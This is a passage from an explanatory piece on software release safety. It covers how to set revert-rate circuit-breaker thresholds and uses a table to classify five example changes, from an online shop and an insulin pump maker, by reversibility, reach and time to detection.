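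Choosing the threshold is harder for merges, because reverts are rare and their number varies by chance. Suppose a team merges 200 changes a day without human approval and normally reverts 1 per cent of them, or two a day. If the breaker trips at six reverts in a day, it will raise a false alarm about once every two months. But if the true revert rate doubles to 2 per cent, the breaker will take nearly five days on average to trip. With a lower threshold, it would trip sooner but interrupt the team more often.

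The breaker should also track each risk tier separately, so that many trivial changes can't hide a problem in the riskier ones. Even a well-designed breaker responds only after harm has happened and someone has noticed it. It works for a gradual decline in quality but doesn't protect against a single change that deletes the customer database.

### Classifying five changes

Whether fast recovery can replace checking depends on whether the team can reverse a change's worst plausible effect, how many people or systems that effect would reach, and how long it would take someone to notice. North's criteria at Rewind are a practical version of the first two factors. A change counts as high-risk, however short it is, if it locks a database table, widens someone's access, or alters the boundary between customers' data.

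The table applies the three properties to four changes at the online shop and one at the insulin pump maker.

| Change | Reversibility | Reach | Time to detection | Can recovery replace checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | Complete, in minutes | Readers of that page | Hours or days | Yes |
| Rename the identity field in the login settings | Complete if it locks customers out, but not if it lets strangers in | Every account | Minutes if it locks customers out, possibly months if it lets strangers in | No |
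| Alter how refunds treat gift vouchers | The code, but only some of the money | Every cancelled voucher order | Days, until customers complain or the accounts don't balance | Only if the shop holds refunds before sending them |
| Delete an apparently unused column of old delivery addresses | Only from a backup | Every past customer | Months, until someone needs an address | Not while the deletion is immediate |
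| Adjust the pump's dose calculation | None for a patient it harms | Every pump that installs the update | Hours to months | No |

The login change is the hardest to classify because an engineer can't easily tell from the one changed line which kind of failure to expect. If it locks everyone out, the shop will hear about it within minutes and can restore the old name. But it could also let strangers in without anyone complaining, so the change has to be classified by that worse failure.

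The shop can move the voucher and address changes to a safer class by redesigning them. It could hold refunds for a day and compare their total with what customers paid before sending any money. It could also hide the address column from the program for three months and delete it only if nothing breaks. With these delays, customers wait longer for their money and the shop stores personal data it may not need. The pump maker can't add a similar delay, because patients need their doses on time.
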